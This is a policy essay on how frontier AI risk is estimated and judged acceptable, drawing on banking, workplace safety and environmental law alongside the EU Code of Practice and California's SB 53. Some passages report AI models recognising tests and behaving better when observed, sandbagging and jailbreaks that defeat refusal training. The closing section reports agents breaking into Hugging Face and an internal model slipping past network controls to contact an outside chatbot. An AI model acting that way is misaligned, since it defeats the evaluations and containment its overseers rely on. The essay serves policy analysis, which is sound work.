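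Developers can still improve the inputs to a risk estimate after they release a model. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor their released models, for example by collecting user reports, paying outsiders to find flaws, or watching for malware that criminals have made with the models. If a signatory had assumed 100 attempts at misuse a year and blocked 400 in the first six months, it would know that its estimate was too low.

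### How banks check their estimates

Banks can check many of their estimates against results within months. A common estimate is value-at-risk. A bank with a one-day value-at-risk of €10 million at the 99% level expects to lose more than €10 million on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. Supervisors compare this prediction with the bank's actual losses, a check called back-testing. In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, adopted rules under which supervisors generally presumed a model was faulty if losses exceeded its value-at-risk estimate on ten or more days in a year.

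Value-at-risk does not show how large the losses would be on the worst days. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks had also fitted their models to calm years. Stress tests help with both problems. A regulator describes a severe recession, with high unemployment and falling house prices, and calculates how much each bank would lose, without having to estimate how likely the recession is. A reference scenario for AI attacks would likewise show how severe an attack could be but not how likely it is.

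Regulators also expect banks to check the models behind their estimates. In banking, a "model" is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as a formula for the chance that a borrower will default. US supervisors first issued detailed guidance on this in 2011, in a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced that letter.

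Under the new guidance, a bank should check that a model's design makes sense, compare its output with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", a critical review by independent experts with enough influence to get the model changed.

The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are new and changing quickly. According to KPMG, the agencies plan to ask for public input on both.

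Frontier developers could adopt effective challenge straight away. Someone who did not write the estimate would question each input and have the power to change it. Comparing the estimate with outcomes is much harder, because a developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 a year will probably never learn whether it was right.

### When a lower estimate saves money

Even with plenty of data and close supervision, banks' estimates of their own risk have been too low. The Basel II international rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, once supervisors had approved each model. If a bank estimated a lower chance that a borrower would default, it could hold less capital, which made lending more profitable.

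*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the results in Germany from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 adopted the new approach. These banks moved their loans to it in stages as supervisors approved the models. During the transition, a bank's own default estimates determined the capital it needed for some loans but not for others, although it made estimates for both.

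Many firms borrowed from two of these banks at once, and sometimes only one of the two loans was under the new rules. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year. For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates for all the loans under the new rules would have raised the required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

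The banks charged an average of 8.8% interest on these loans, compared with 7.9% on the others. This suggests they recognised the risk when setting rates, even though their reports to supervisors understated it. The underestimates were also larger at banks that were shorter of capital, which had more to gain from them.

The study can't prove that anyone deliberately falsified a figure. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when the rules changed, and the problem was worse for loans made afterwards. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The new models ranked borrowers by risk well, slightly better than the old ones, but underestimated the overall level of risk. A supervisor who checked only the ranking could have missed this.

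A frontier developer has a similar incentive, because a lower estimate of risk may allow an earlier release or cheaper safeguards. It also has more freedom than the banks did, since it can choose the scenario, the tests and the experts. The German banks' bias was measurable because thousands of borrowers eventually repaid or defaulted. Nobody could detect an equally large bias in developers' estimates this way.

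### Products that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a measurement can mislead even when a regulator sets the test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

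AI models can also behave differently when they are being tested. In 2025 researchers found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance. Developers reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a scenario was probably a test, and in some experiments the models misbehaved less when they did. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in February 2026, found that this ability had become more common.

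The Code lists a model's ability to recognise an evaluation as a possible source of systemic risk. It also requires signatories to minimise the chance that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

Unlike Volkswagen, an AI developer may have no intent to cheat. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to defeat the test, and investigators could look for the code and the people who had approved it. An AI model may learn what tests look like without anyone planning it, because tests are often artificial or because its training data includes published examples. The test results may then mislead the developer as well as the regulator, so a law that punished only deliberate cheating would miss most of the problem.

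A test result is still valid if the model recognises the test but behaves as it would for a customer. Developers can check this by making tests more realistic and comparing the results with the model's behaviour after release. European regulators did something similar for cars in 2017, when they added emissions tests on the road.

Training a model to stop mentioning tests is riskier, because it may remove the mentions, which are a useful sign, without changing the behaviour. The Code requires signatories to report the limitations of their safeguards and gives a closely related example, in which training on instances of bad behaviour makes later ones harder to detect.

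If a developer knows that its model detects when it is being tested, and reports a good result without disclosing this, its conduct is much closer to Volkswagen's. In California, the report could violate the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In the EU, it would weaken the developer's evidence that it had tested the model properly.

### Rough numbers or words

People understand words like "low" very differently, which is a problem if a developer facing so much uncertainty uses only such a word to describe a risk. In 1951 US intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped oversee the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

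Murray and colleagues make a similar case for publishing rough figures. If one expert expects 50 attacks a year and another expects 5,000, the two can see where they disagree and look for evidence. Murray and colleagues also criticise the capability thresholds in company frameworks, because a developer that doesn't measure the risk itself can't show how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are sufficient.

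Critics of such figures worry about false precision. A risk of 0.2 attacks a year looks like a measurement even if every input was a guess, and people who see only the final figure may forget this. A company under pressure to release a model can also adjust several inputs slightly, each within a defensible range, until the result looks acceptable, which is a serious concern given the German banks' experience.

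Most of these dangers come from giving a single figure without showing how it was calculated. The AI Office could ask each signatory for a range, the source of every input and the result under the most pessimistic plausible assumptions. In the hospital example, the signatory would report a range of 0.02 to 2 extra attacks a year. Officials could then see that a better count of attempted attacks would narrow the range far more than another round of model tests.

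## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A developer that expects its model to cause between 0.02 and 2 extra attacks on hospitals a year still has to decide whether that is too many. The answer depends on how much danger people will accept in return for a technology's benefits, so more testing can't settle it. Frontier AI law mostly leaves developers to set the limit themselves, whereas in most older regulatory regimes someone other than the company sets it.

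### Limits on the chance of death

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published numerical risk limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which sorts risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable, and HSE usually doesn't ask companies to reduce it further. In the middle region, people tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided the company keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

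The top region begins at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The bottom region begins at 1 in a million for both.

Those figures limit the risk to each individual. HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once, under which the risk from a single major industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the findings and, after safety improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. Officials therefore based the general criterion on a judgment made by elected politicians.

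HSE describes its numbers as guidelines. It warns that the 1 in 5,000 figure applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam. Sites that exceeded the figure did not automatically have to close. Estimates from the 2000s put about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard installations above it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors of these sites that HSE's policy was not to force companies to reduce risk when the only concern was the number of people who might die in a single accident. Companies were to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily and leave bigger ones until they replaced the plant.

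### Weighing safety against cost

The ALARP test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The test favours safety, because an employer may have to take a precaution even when its cost exceeds its benefit.

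Suppose a chemical company could spend £2 million on a second wall around a tank, and the wall would prevent an expected 0.5 deaths over the life of the plant. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is £825,000 and the wall costs 2.4 times as much. The guidance mentions a suggested upper limit of ten times the benefit for risks close to intolerable, and a lower limit for smaller risks. The company would probably have to build the wall if the site's risk was near the top of the middle region, but perhaps not if it was near the bottom. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* adds that the judgment should reflect the possibility that many people could die at once.

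HSE also expects companies to follow established good practice, no matter how low they estimate their risk to be. This rule would be useful for AI, where risk estimates are so uncertain, because it would prevent developers from using an optimistic estimate to avoid a standard precaution.

American courts balance risk against usefulness when someone claims that a product's design was defective. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court told juries to consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had. In a later case over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, the appeals court noted that changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank in a rear collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour. The jury in such a case sets the limit only for the product in front of it, and only after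 someone has been hurt, so a developer deciding whether to release a model can only try to predict what a jury would think.

### The best controls available

EU environmental law starts from what technology can achieve. Large factories and power stations need permits based on best available techniques, the most effective controls an industry can use on a commercial scale at a viable cost. The European Commission exchanges information with industry, member states and environmental groups, then publishes the emission levels that plants using these techniques achieve. National authorities write limits into each permit, but can relax them if compliance would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth.

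The nearest equivalent in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is "state of the art", which must go beyond best practice. Best practice means whatever developers of these models accept as working best. Signatories recognise that they will often need at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The definition of "state of the art" has no cost test, so as written it is stricter than the environmental standard, although the Code also calls for measures in proportion to the risk.

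In practice the AI standard is looser, because no public body publishes a list of state-of-the-art safeguards and the results a developer should achieve with them. The signatory makes its own argument and records its reasons in case the AI Office asks for them.

Meeting a technology-based standard also doesn't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable. HSE complains that such standards can be too strict, since they would require furniture factories to be as clean as those that produce medicines. For frontier AI they could also be too lenient, because a developer might install the best safeguards yet invented and still have a model too dangerous to release.

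### Acting on incomplete evidence

A dispute over antibiotics shows how the precautionary principle works in EU law. In 1998 the EU banned several antibiotics in animal feed, including one made by Pfizer, out of concern that they would help bacteria become resistant to human medicines. Pfizer argued that the science was inadequate. In 2002 an EU court upheld the ban, ruling that the authorities did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent but could not act on mere speculation. It also held that the EU's political institutions were responsible for choosing the level of protection for society.

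A recital in the Code says the principle applies particularly to systemic risks that developers cannot yet assess fully because the data are missing or poor. Its only stated consequence is that signatories should take account of current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. A signatory might therefore have to consider what its model could do with next year's tools, but the recital doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable in the meantime.

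Bank regulators deal with uncertainty by choosing a confidence level. Under the Basel rules for banks that use their own credit-risk models, a bank needs enough capital to absorb its loan losses in all but about one year in 1,000. The international supervisors on the Basel Committee chose this 99.9% confidence level, and legislators and regulators wrote it into law. The Committee said it set the level so high partly to allow for errors in the banks' own estimates. Public authorities therefore decided both how safe banks should be and how much to trust the banks' estimates.

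### What signatories of the Code must decide

Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a signatory to explain and justify how it will decide whether its model's systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory defines tiers for each risk, which must be measurable and refer to what the model can do. They can also refer to how the model tends to behave or to an estimate of the risk itself. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the signatory plans ahead for more dangerous capabilities. If tiers don't suit a risk, the signatory can use other criteria, but not for the four risks that every signatory must assess.

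In a hypothetical example, a developer tests its model on 100 practical problems in a biology laboratory. It sets tier 1 at fewer than 40 correct answers, tier 2 at 40 to 59, tier 3 at 60 to 79 and tier 4 at 80 or more. Higher tiers require stronger safeguards. The model gets 54 correct, which puts it in tier 2.

The developer must then add a safety margin in case the model improves after the test, the test missed some of its abilities, or people get around the safeguards. If the developer thinks that its testers missed about five correct answers and that better tools could soon add another four, it should treat the score as 63 and apply the safeguards for tier 3. It would need a further margin in case those safeguards fail. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often leave out such margins.

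Finally, the signatory must show that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Suppose a developer accepts a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe a year. If its model poses four separate yearly risks of 1 in 10,000, each is below the limit, but together they exceed it, at about 1 in 2,500. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies usually judge risks one at a time in their frameworks and write little about how to combine them. Combining them is hard because deaths, stolen money and damage to elections have no common unit.

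Under the Code, a signatory may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. One unacceptable risk is enough to fail this test, however safe the model is in other respects. The Code therefore appears to rule out offsetting a higher risk in one place with a lower risk elsewhere, which some industries allow companies to do.

The Code does not say what level of risk is acceptable. As CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, developers choose the level themselves. A signatory can later revise its framework, and the Code sets no waiting period between loosening a tier and releasing a model under the new one, although the AI Office would see the change and could challenge the justification. CSET is therefore too optimistic when it argues that fixing the level in advance stops developers from adjusting it when they want to release a model.

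### Why 50 casualties is not a limit

California's SB 53 leaves even more to the developer. It requires large developers to describe their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities but sets none itself in the text that AGORA reproduces. The legislature found that public safety would depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but this finding is a statement of purpose and gives no figure for acceptable risk.

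The figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the law's definition of catastrophic risk only describes how severe the harm must be. The definition doesn't specify how often such harm would be tolerable, or how likely it must be to count as a "material" risk.

HSE's criterion specifies both a number of deaths and a frequency. Suppose a developer estimates that its models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills 50 or more people. That is five times the limit HSE sets for one industrial site. Under SB 53, the developer could publish the estimate, explain why it finds the risk acceptable and release its next model.

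Now suppose five developers each reduce their risk to exactly 1 in 5,000. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes such an event in a given year is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)⁵ ≈ 1/1,000

Five developers can each be at the limit while the public faces five times that risk. The risks from chemical sites add up in the same way across a country, and HSE's criterion doesn't cap the total. But people who live beside one site are usually far from most of the others, while everyone may be exposed to the risk from all five developers at once, because a pathogen or a cyberattack can spread from anywhere.

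To keep the total risk at 1 in 5,000, each of the five developers would have to stay below 1 in 25,000. If a sixth entered, the others would have to accept a lower limit. No company can set these limits for its rivals, so limiting the total requires a public authority.

The figure would also have to fall for larger disasters. The HSE guidance for inspectors assumes that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths:

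highest tolerable frequency = 1/5,000 × 50/N

N is the minimum number of deaths. For 5,000 deaths, the result is 1 in 500,000 a year.

These calculations illustrate the kind of decision that AI law lacks, but they don't show that 1 in 5,000 is the right figure for AI. Estimates are also too rough for a developer to prove that it meets such a limit. If an estimate of 1 in 1,000 could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, which could be above or below HSE's limit.

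### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Because risk is hard to estimate, developers mostly set capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of harm directly, for example by prohibiting a model that raises the annual chance of a deadly attack by more than one in a million.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* that risk thresholds are better grounded, because they refer to the harm society wants to prevent, but that capability thresholds are easier to test. They therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then base most decisions on those capabilities. If risk estimates become more reliable, companies could use risk thresholds more directly.

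Regulators can use a risk threshold directly in aviation, where they set the figure and manufacturers have extensive records on the parts that might fail. Ziosi and colleagues, citing the same work, report that under the US standard, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

AI companies have mostly skipped the first step that Koessler and colleagues recommend. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed stated an acceptable combination of probability and severity. In its framework, OpenAI counted harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but gave no acceptable probability. xAI gave a figure for certain kinds of misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but no tolerance for loss of control. Google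 DeepMind explicitly declined to link its thresholds for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, to any rule on acceptable risk.

Companies also use their thresholds differently. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some, such as Meta, use a threshold as the point at which development or release stops. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, use a series of thresholds that each require stronger safeguards. Either method can work, but outsiders can't easily compare the results.

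A capability threshold can also miss changes outside the model. If the number of criminal groups able to use a model doubles, the danger may double while the model's test score stays the same. A developer with a risk threshold would then have to revisit its decision, but one with only a capability threshold could leave its safeguards as they were. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve companies promised little or no monitoring of changes outside the model.

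### When a competitor releases first

Several frameworks let a company consider competitors' models when setting its own safeguards. Stelling and colleagues describe three examples from 2025. Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to justify a release by showing that it added little risk compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Under Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite, the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that in that case it would also acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to act.

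OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a similar clause with more conditions. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for a cyberattack, a developer that refuses to provide such instructions loses customers without protecting the victims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

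The argument for accepting as much risk as a rival does works only when the two models are close substitutes for an attacker. If they have different weaknesses, the second model gives an attacker another chance to get help. The argument fails for loss of control, because a model that escapes its developer's oversight adds a new danger even if a rival's model already has.

Small increases in risk also accumulate. If every company may release a model that raises the existing risk by up to 10%, seven such releases can nearly double it (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), even though each adds little. Ziosi and colleagues report that critics compare this to slowly boiling a frog. This accumulation is the strongest objection to competitor clauses, because the public bears the combined risk while each company counts only its own addition.

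European transport regulation uses comparison more safely than a competitor clause, which lets the safety standard fall to match a careless rival. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one, so the standard can stay the same or rise as systems improve.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. The exclusion doesn't apply if the information is available only from foundation models, such as a competitor's chatbot. A developer can still write a competitor clause into its framework, because the law lets developers choose their own thresholds.

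The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has no general clause that lets developers take more risk because their competitors do, and a signatory must justify the risk from its own model as acceptable. However, the Code exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable one is already free to download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But as open models improve, increasingly powerful models will qualify for the exemption, whether or not the open ones were safe to release.

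### Who should set the limit

The argument for flexible management duties also supports letting companies set the limit on acceptable risk, since they know their models best and can change the limit within days when new evidence appears.

Knowing how a model works doesn't entitle a company to decide how many other people it may put at risk. CSET warns that commercial interests could easily make companies less cautious. General risk-management methods can make this worse. For example, Ziosi and colleagues describe risk-bearing capacity, which measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability, so a rich company could bear a risk that would be intolerable for everyone else.

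A legislature has the authority to make that choice, but members may not want to vote for a figure that implies some number of deaths is acceptable. They can delegate the choice, as Britain in effect did with HSE. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators should ultimately define risk thresholds. A regulator can revise a figure without a new statute, though it needs enough independence and expertise to resist the companies it supervises.

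The affected public could take part through citizens' panels or consultations. HSE argued that the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks and how companies control them. It rejected experts' objection, once made about nuclear risk, that ordinary people could not understand the figures or did not want to know them. People can reasonably disagree about whether faster medical research is worth a small added chance of an engineered epidemic, and technical knowledge doesn't settle that disagreement. However, a panel would have trouble judging secret test results, and people in other countries would bear some of the risk but could not join the panel.

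Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they assessed had documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance about it.

Bank regulation suggests a workable way to divide the work between government and developers. A public authority would consult the people affected, then set the tolerable risk of severe harms and an allowance for uncertainty. Developers would use these to define capability tiers for their own models, and officials would check that the tiers were consistent with them. Developers would keep the technical work, for which they are best qualified, but could no longer raise the risk limit because a rival had released something dangerous. As banks did, they would have an incentive to underestimate their risk, so the limit's effectiveness would depend on how well officials could challenge their estimates.

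## Reducing the risk and justifying release

If a model fails its developer's acceptance test, the developer has to make it safer or hold it back. Product engineers rank safeguards by how reliably they work. Most AI safeguards fit that ranking, but the most common one, training a model to refuse harmful requests, fits badly. The EU and California also require developers to document their safety work when they release a model, but only the EU's Code makes them justify the risk that remains.

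### The order of safeguards

Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, a manufacturer first makes a product's design safer, then adds guards and protective devices, and finally gives users information such as warnings. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, a safer design is likely to keep working, but a guard can fail and users may ignore a warning. A water company following this order would first consider replacing its chlorine gas with ultraviolet light, then fit automatic valves, and only then put up warning signs.

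Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives examples of safeguards but doesn't rank them. The Code covers the security of model weights separately in Commitment 6, which requires signatories to specify which attackers they intend to keep out. The table sorts the main safeguards into the three steps.

| Step in product safety | Nearest AI safeguard | How it can fail |
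|---|---|---|
| Safer design | Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | The filter misses some material, or a user supplies it later |
| Somewhere between design and guard | Training the model to refuse harmful requests | A user rewords the request or retrains the model |
| Protective device | Filters on what goes into and comes out of the model | An attacker disguises the request |
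| Protective device | Staged access, such as vetted users first | A vetted user misuses the model or loses control of an account |
| Protective device | Security for the model weights | A hacker or an employee copies them |
| Information | Usage rules and documentation | Users ignore them |

Data filtering comes closest to safe design because it is meant to keep the model from learning something dangerous. It seems to work better for complex scientific knowledge than for simple tendencies such as abusive language, according to Ziosi and colleagues. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of several models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that material. However, they could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, so connecting a filtered model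 to a search engine could undo much of the benefit. Filters also make mistakes, particularly when the data covers many languages, and can remove biology material that medical researchers need.

Refusal training changes how a model behaves but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a clever prompt or fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) can bring back what it suppressed. Ziosi and colleagues report the same weakness in machine unlearning, which tries to remove a capability after training. They also cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and others. The total doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, but it shows that developers can't treat trained behaviour as a design guarantee, the way a toymaker can when a toy has no sharp edges.

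The Code partly allows for this by requiring safeguards to be robust enough against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. Refusal training might therefore be adequate for a model that the developer hosts behind filters, but inadequate for the same model once anyone can download and retrain it.

### When the developer must hold back

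Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must deal with them before proceeding. It must keep the model off the market, restrict its use, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the risk assessment.

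The duty to look ahead is useful because risk can change with how a model is used, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a developer finds a model acceptable partly because no customer has connected it to automated laboratory equipment, and then learns that a large customer will do so next month. The developer has to act before the customer connects it.

In product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have. Recalling a hosted model is easy because it runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI already has systems for taking down the models it serves to customers. Such a recall can reach every user at once, whereas many car owners never respond to a recall letter. But it can't recover malware or instructions that the model has already produced. It could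 also disrupt a hospital that relies on the model, so developers may hesitate to recall it.

A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. It can delete its own copy and stop offering downloads, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. The Code's security duty ends when the developer publishes the weights, because they are no longer secret. The developer must still update its risk assessment if the reasons for release no longer hold, but it can do little in response. Its original decision to release therefore has to account for uses by people who have removed the safeguards. Stolen weights cause the same problem, so a developer can fully recall a hosted model only if it has kept the weights secure.

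### Chemicals and organisms that nobody can take back

Environmental law has dealt with irreversible releases before. The United States banned the manufacture of PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, in 1979, but they still turn up in fish and people. For chemicals that persist and build up in living things, the EU's REACH regulation assumes that a manufacturer can't reliably estimate long-term exposure. The manufacturer must therefore minimise emissions throughout the chemical's life and can't rely on a calculation that exposure will stay below a safe level.

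EU law on genetically modified organisms goes further, requiring official consent before anyone releases one into the environment. Developers are expected to move from containment to small trials and then wider release, taking each step only if the results of the last one support it. Introduced species show why this caution makes sense. Australia released cane toads in 1935 to eat beetles in sugar-cane fields, but the toads failed to control the beetles and spread across much of the north of the country.

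Unlike both, published weights don't reproduce without human help, and they may become less dangerous as defenders gain access to better models. Publishing weights also lets independent researchers study a model closely and frees customers from depending on one supplier. These benefits weigh against a general ban, but there is still a case for delay.

The Code mentions one form of delay, withholding the weights at first. A developer could host a model for six months, watch how people try to misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Hosting would provide weaker evidence than a field trial, because people would use the model with its safeguards on, while publication would let them remove the safeguards.

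### What goes into a Model Report

A signatory uses its Model Report to justify releasing a model. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed explanation of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The signatory must also state how it decided to release the model and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

The most valuable item may be the list of foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might consider the risk of a biological attack acceptable because its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests and the model's weights are secret. It would then list a widely shared way around the filters, or theft of the weights, as events that would undermine its reasoning. If either happened, the developer would struggle to argue that nothing important had changed.

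Besides the random test samples, the report must include the results of all relevant evaluations and explain how the developer ran them. The developer must also outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months and report wider changes, such as a new training method or a decline in the readability of a model's written reasoning.

A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Possible grounds include new tools, a serious incident, or better test methods that show the original assessment was wrong. If the signatory is deliberately changing the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, the signatory will release a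 more capable model within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to an approved reference.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report. The signatory can send it on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and has already received an interim version giving the signatory's main reasons. Officials may therefore not read the full argument for a model's safety until millions of people are using it.

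The Seveso safety report, which large chemical sites must write, reverses this order. The operator must show that it has identified its major hazards and taken the measures needed to control them. For a new site, it sends the authority the report before construction or operation begins, and the authority must give its conclusions before the operator goes ahead. If the safety measures are seriously deficient, the authority must prohibit the site from operating. However, the operator may have to review its report only every five years, which would be far too slow for AI.

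### Safety cases

A Model Report has much in common with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The author starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller ones that readers can check. For an AI model, the main claim might be that it won't give a novice meaningful help in making a pathogen. One smaller claim might be that the filters block dangerous requests, supported by the results of attacks by expert testers. Another might be that the company will detect people who keep trying and close their accounts. A reader who doubts the tests can see which claims depend on them.

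After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write a safety case for each installation and have HSE accept it before operating the installation. The Code calls for a detailed justification, but it doesn't require developers to structure it as a safety case or have anyone accept it.

A safety case can also hide danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazards involved, largely because the people writing it, who treated the work as paperwork, assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe.

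Ziosi and colleagues question how well safety cases suit AI, because engineers designed them for mature systems and they work less well when the risks are numerous or poorly defined. A well-organised argument about known hazards can also make people overlook unknown ones. This is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof of safety, but the alternative is usually a less organised argument with the same gaps.

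Developers have started to use the term "safety case" more widely. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By November, according to Raj, OpenAI required every research job involving AI agents to have an approved safety case. These documents are probably simpler than safety cases in aviation, because OpenAI seems unlikely to have reached that standard in six weeks.

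### California's public report

SB 53 requires a shorter document, called a transparency report, but makes it public. In AGORA's text of the law, every frontier developer must publish one by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must list basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to follow its framework. The developer can include all of this in the system card that companies already publish with new models.

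The law doesn't require the developer to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable or what would change its mind. It doesn't require raw test samples or regular updates either.

California lets outside researchers look for mistakes but gives them little information. The EU approach has the opposite weakness. The AI Office gets much more detail, but a signatory has to publish a summary of its Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may learn very little. Requiring both a full report for officials and a public summary would fix much of this without revealing secrets to attackers.

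### What the law required of OpenAI in 2026

Several decisions in 2026 show how far the duty to hold back influences companies. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own framework, but the law does not directly require it to stop training. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and as its public summary for the Code. The framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. It also allows development to continue if the risk is acceptable, which implies, but does not explicitly state, that development should otherwise stop.

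OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a separate voluntary policy, is stricter about development. If a model reaches the "Critical" capability threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model. Measure 4.2 of the Code also covers development, but the Commission would have difficulty enforcing that part before a model reaches the market.

**The August pause.** On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement-learning training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited as background the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. No law specifically required a pause, but OpenAI's voluntary policy called for safeguards if Astra reached that threshold, and pausing was one way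 to gain time to build them.

Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal OpenAI model, while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog post, found a gap in the company's network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Staff had expected an automatic stop, which did not happen. The episode illustrates that monitoring reduces harm only if a person or an automated system acts on the alarm in time.

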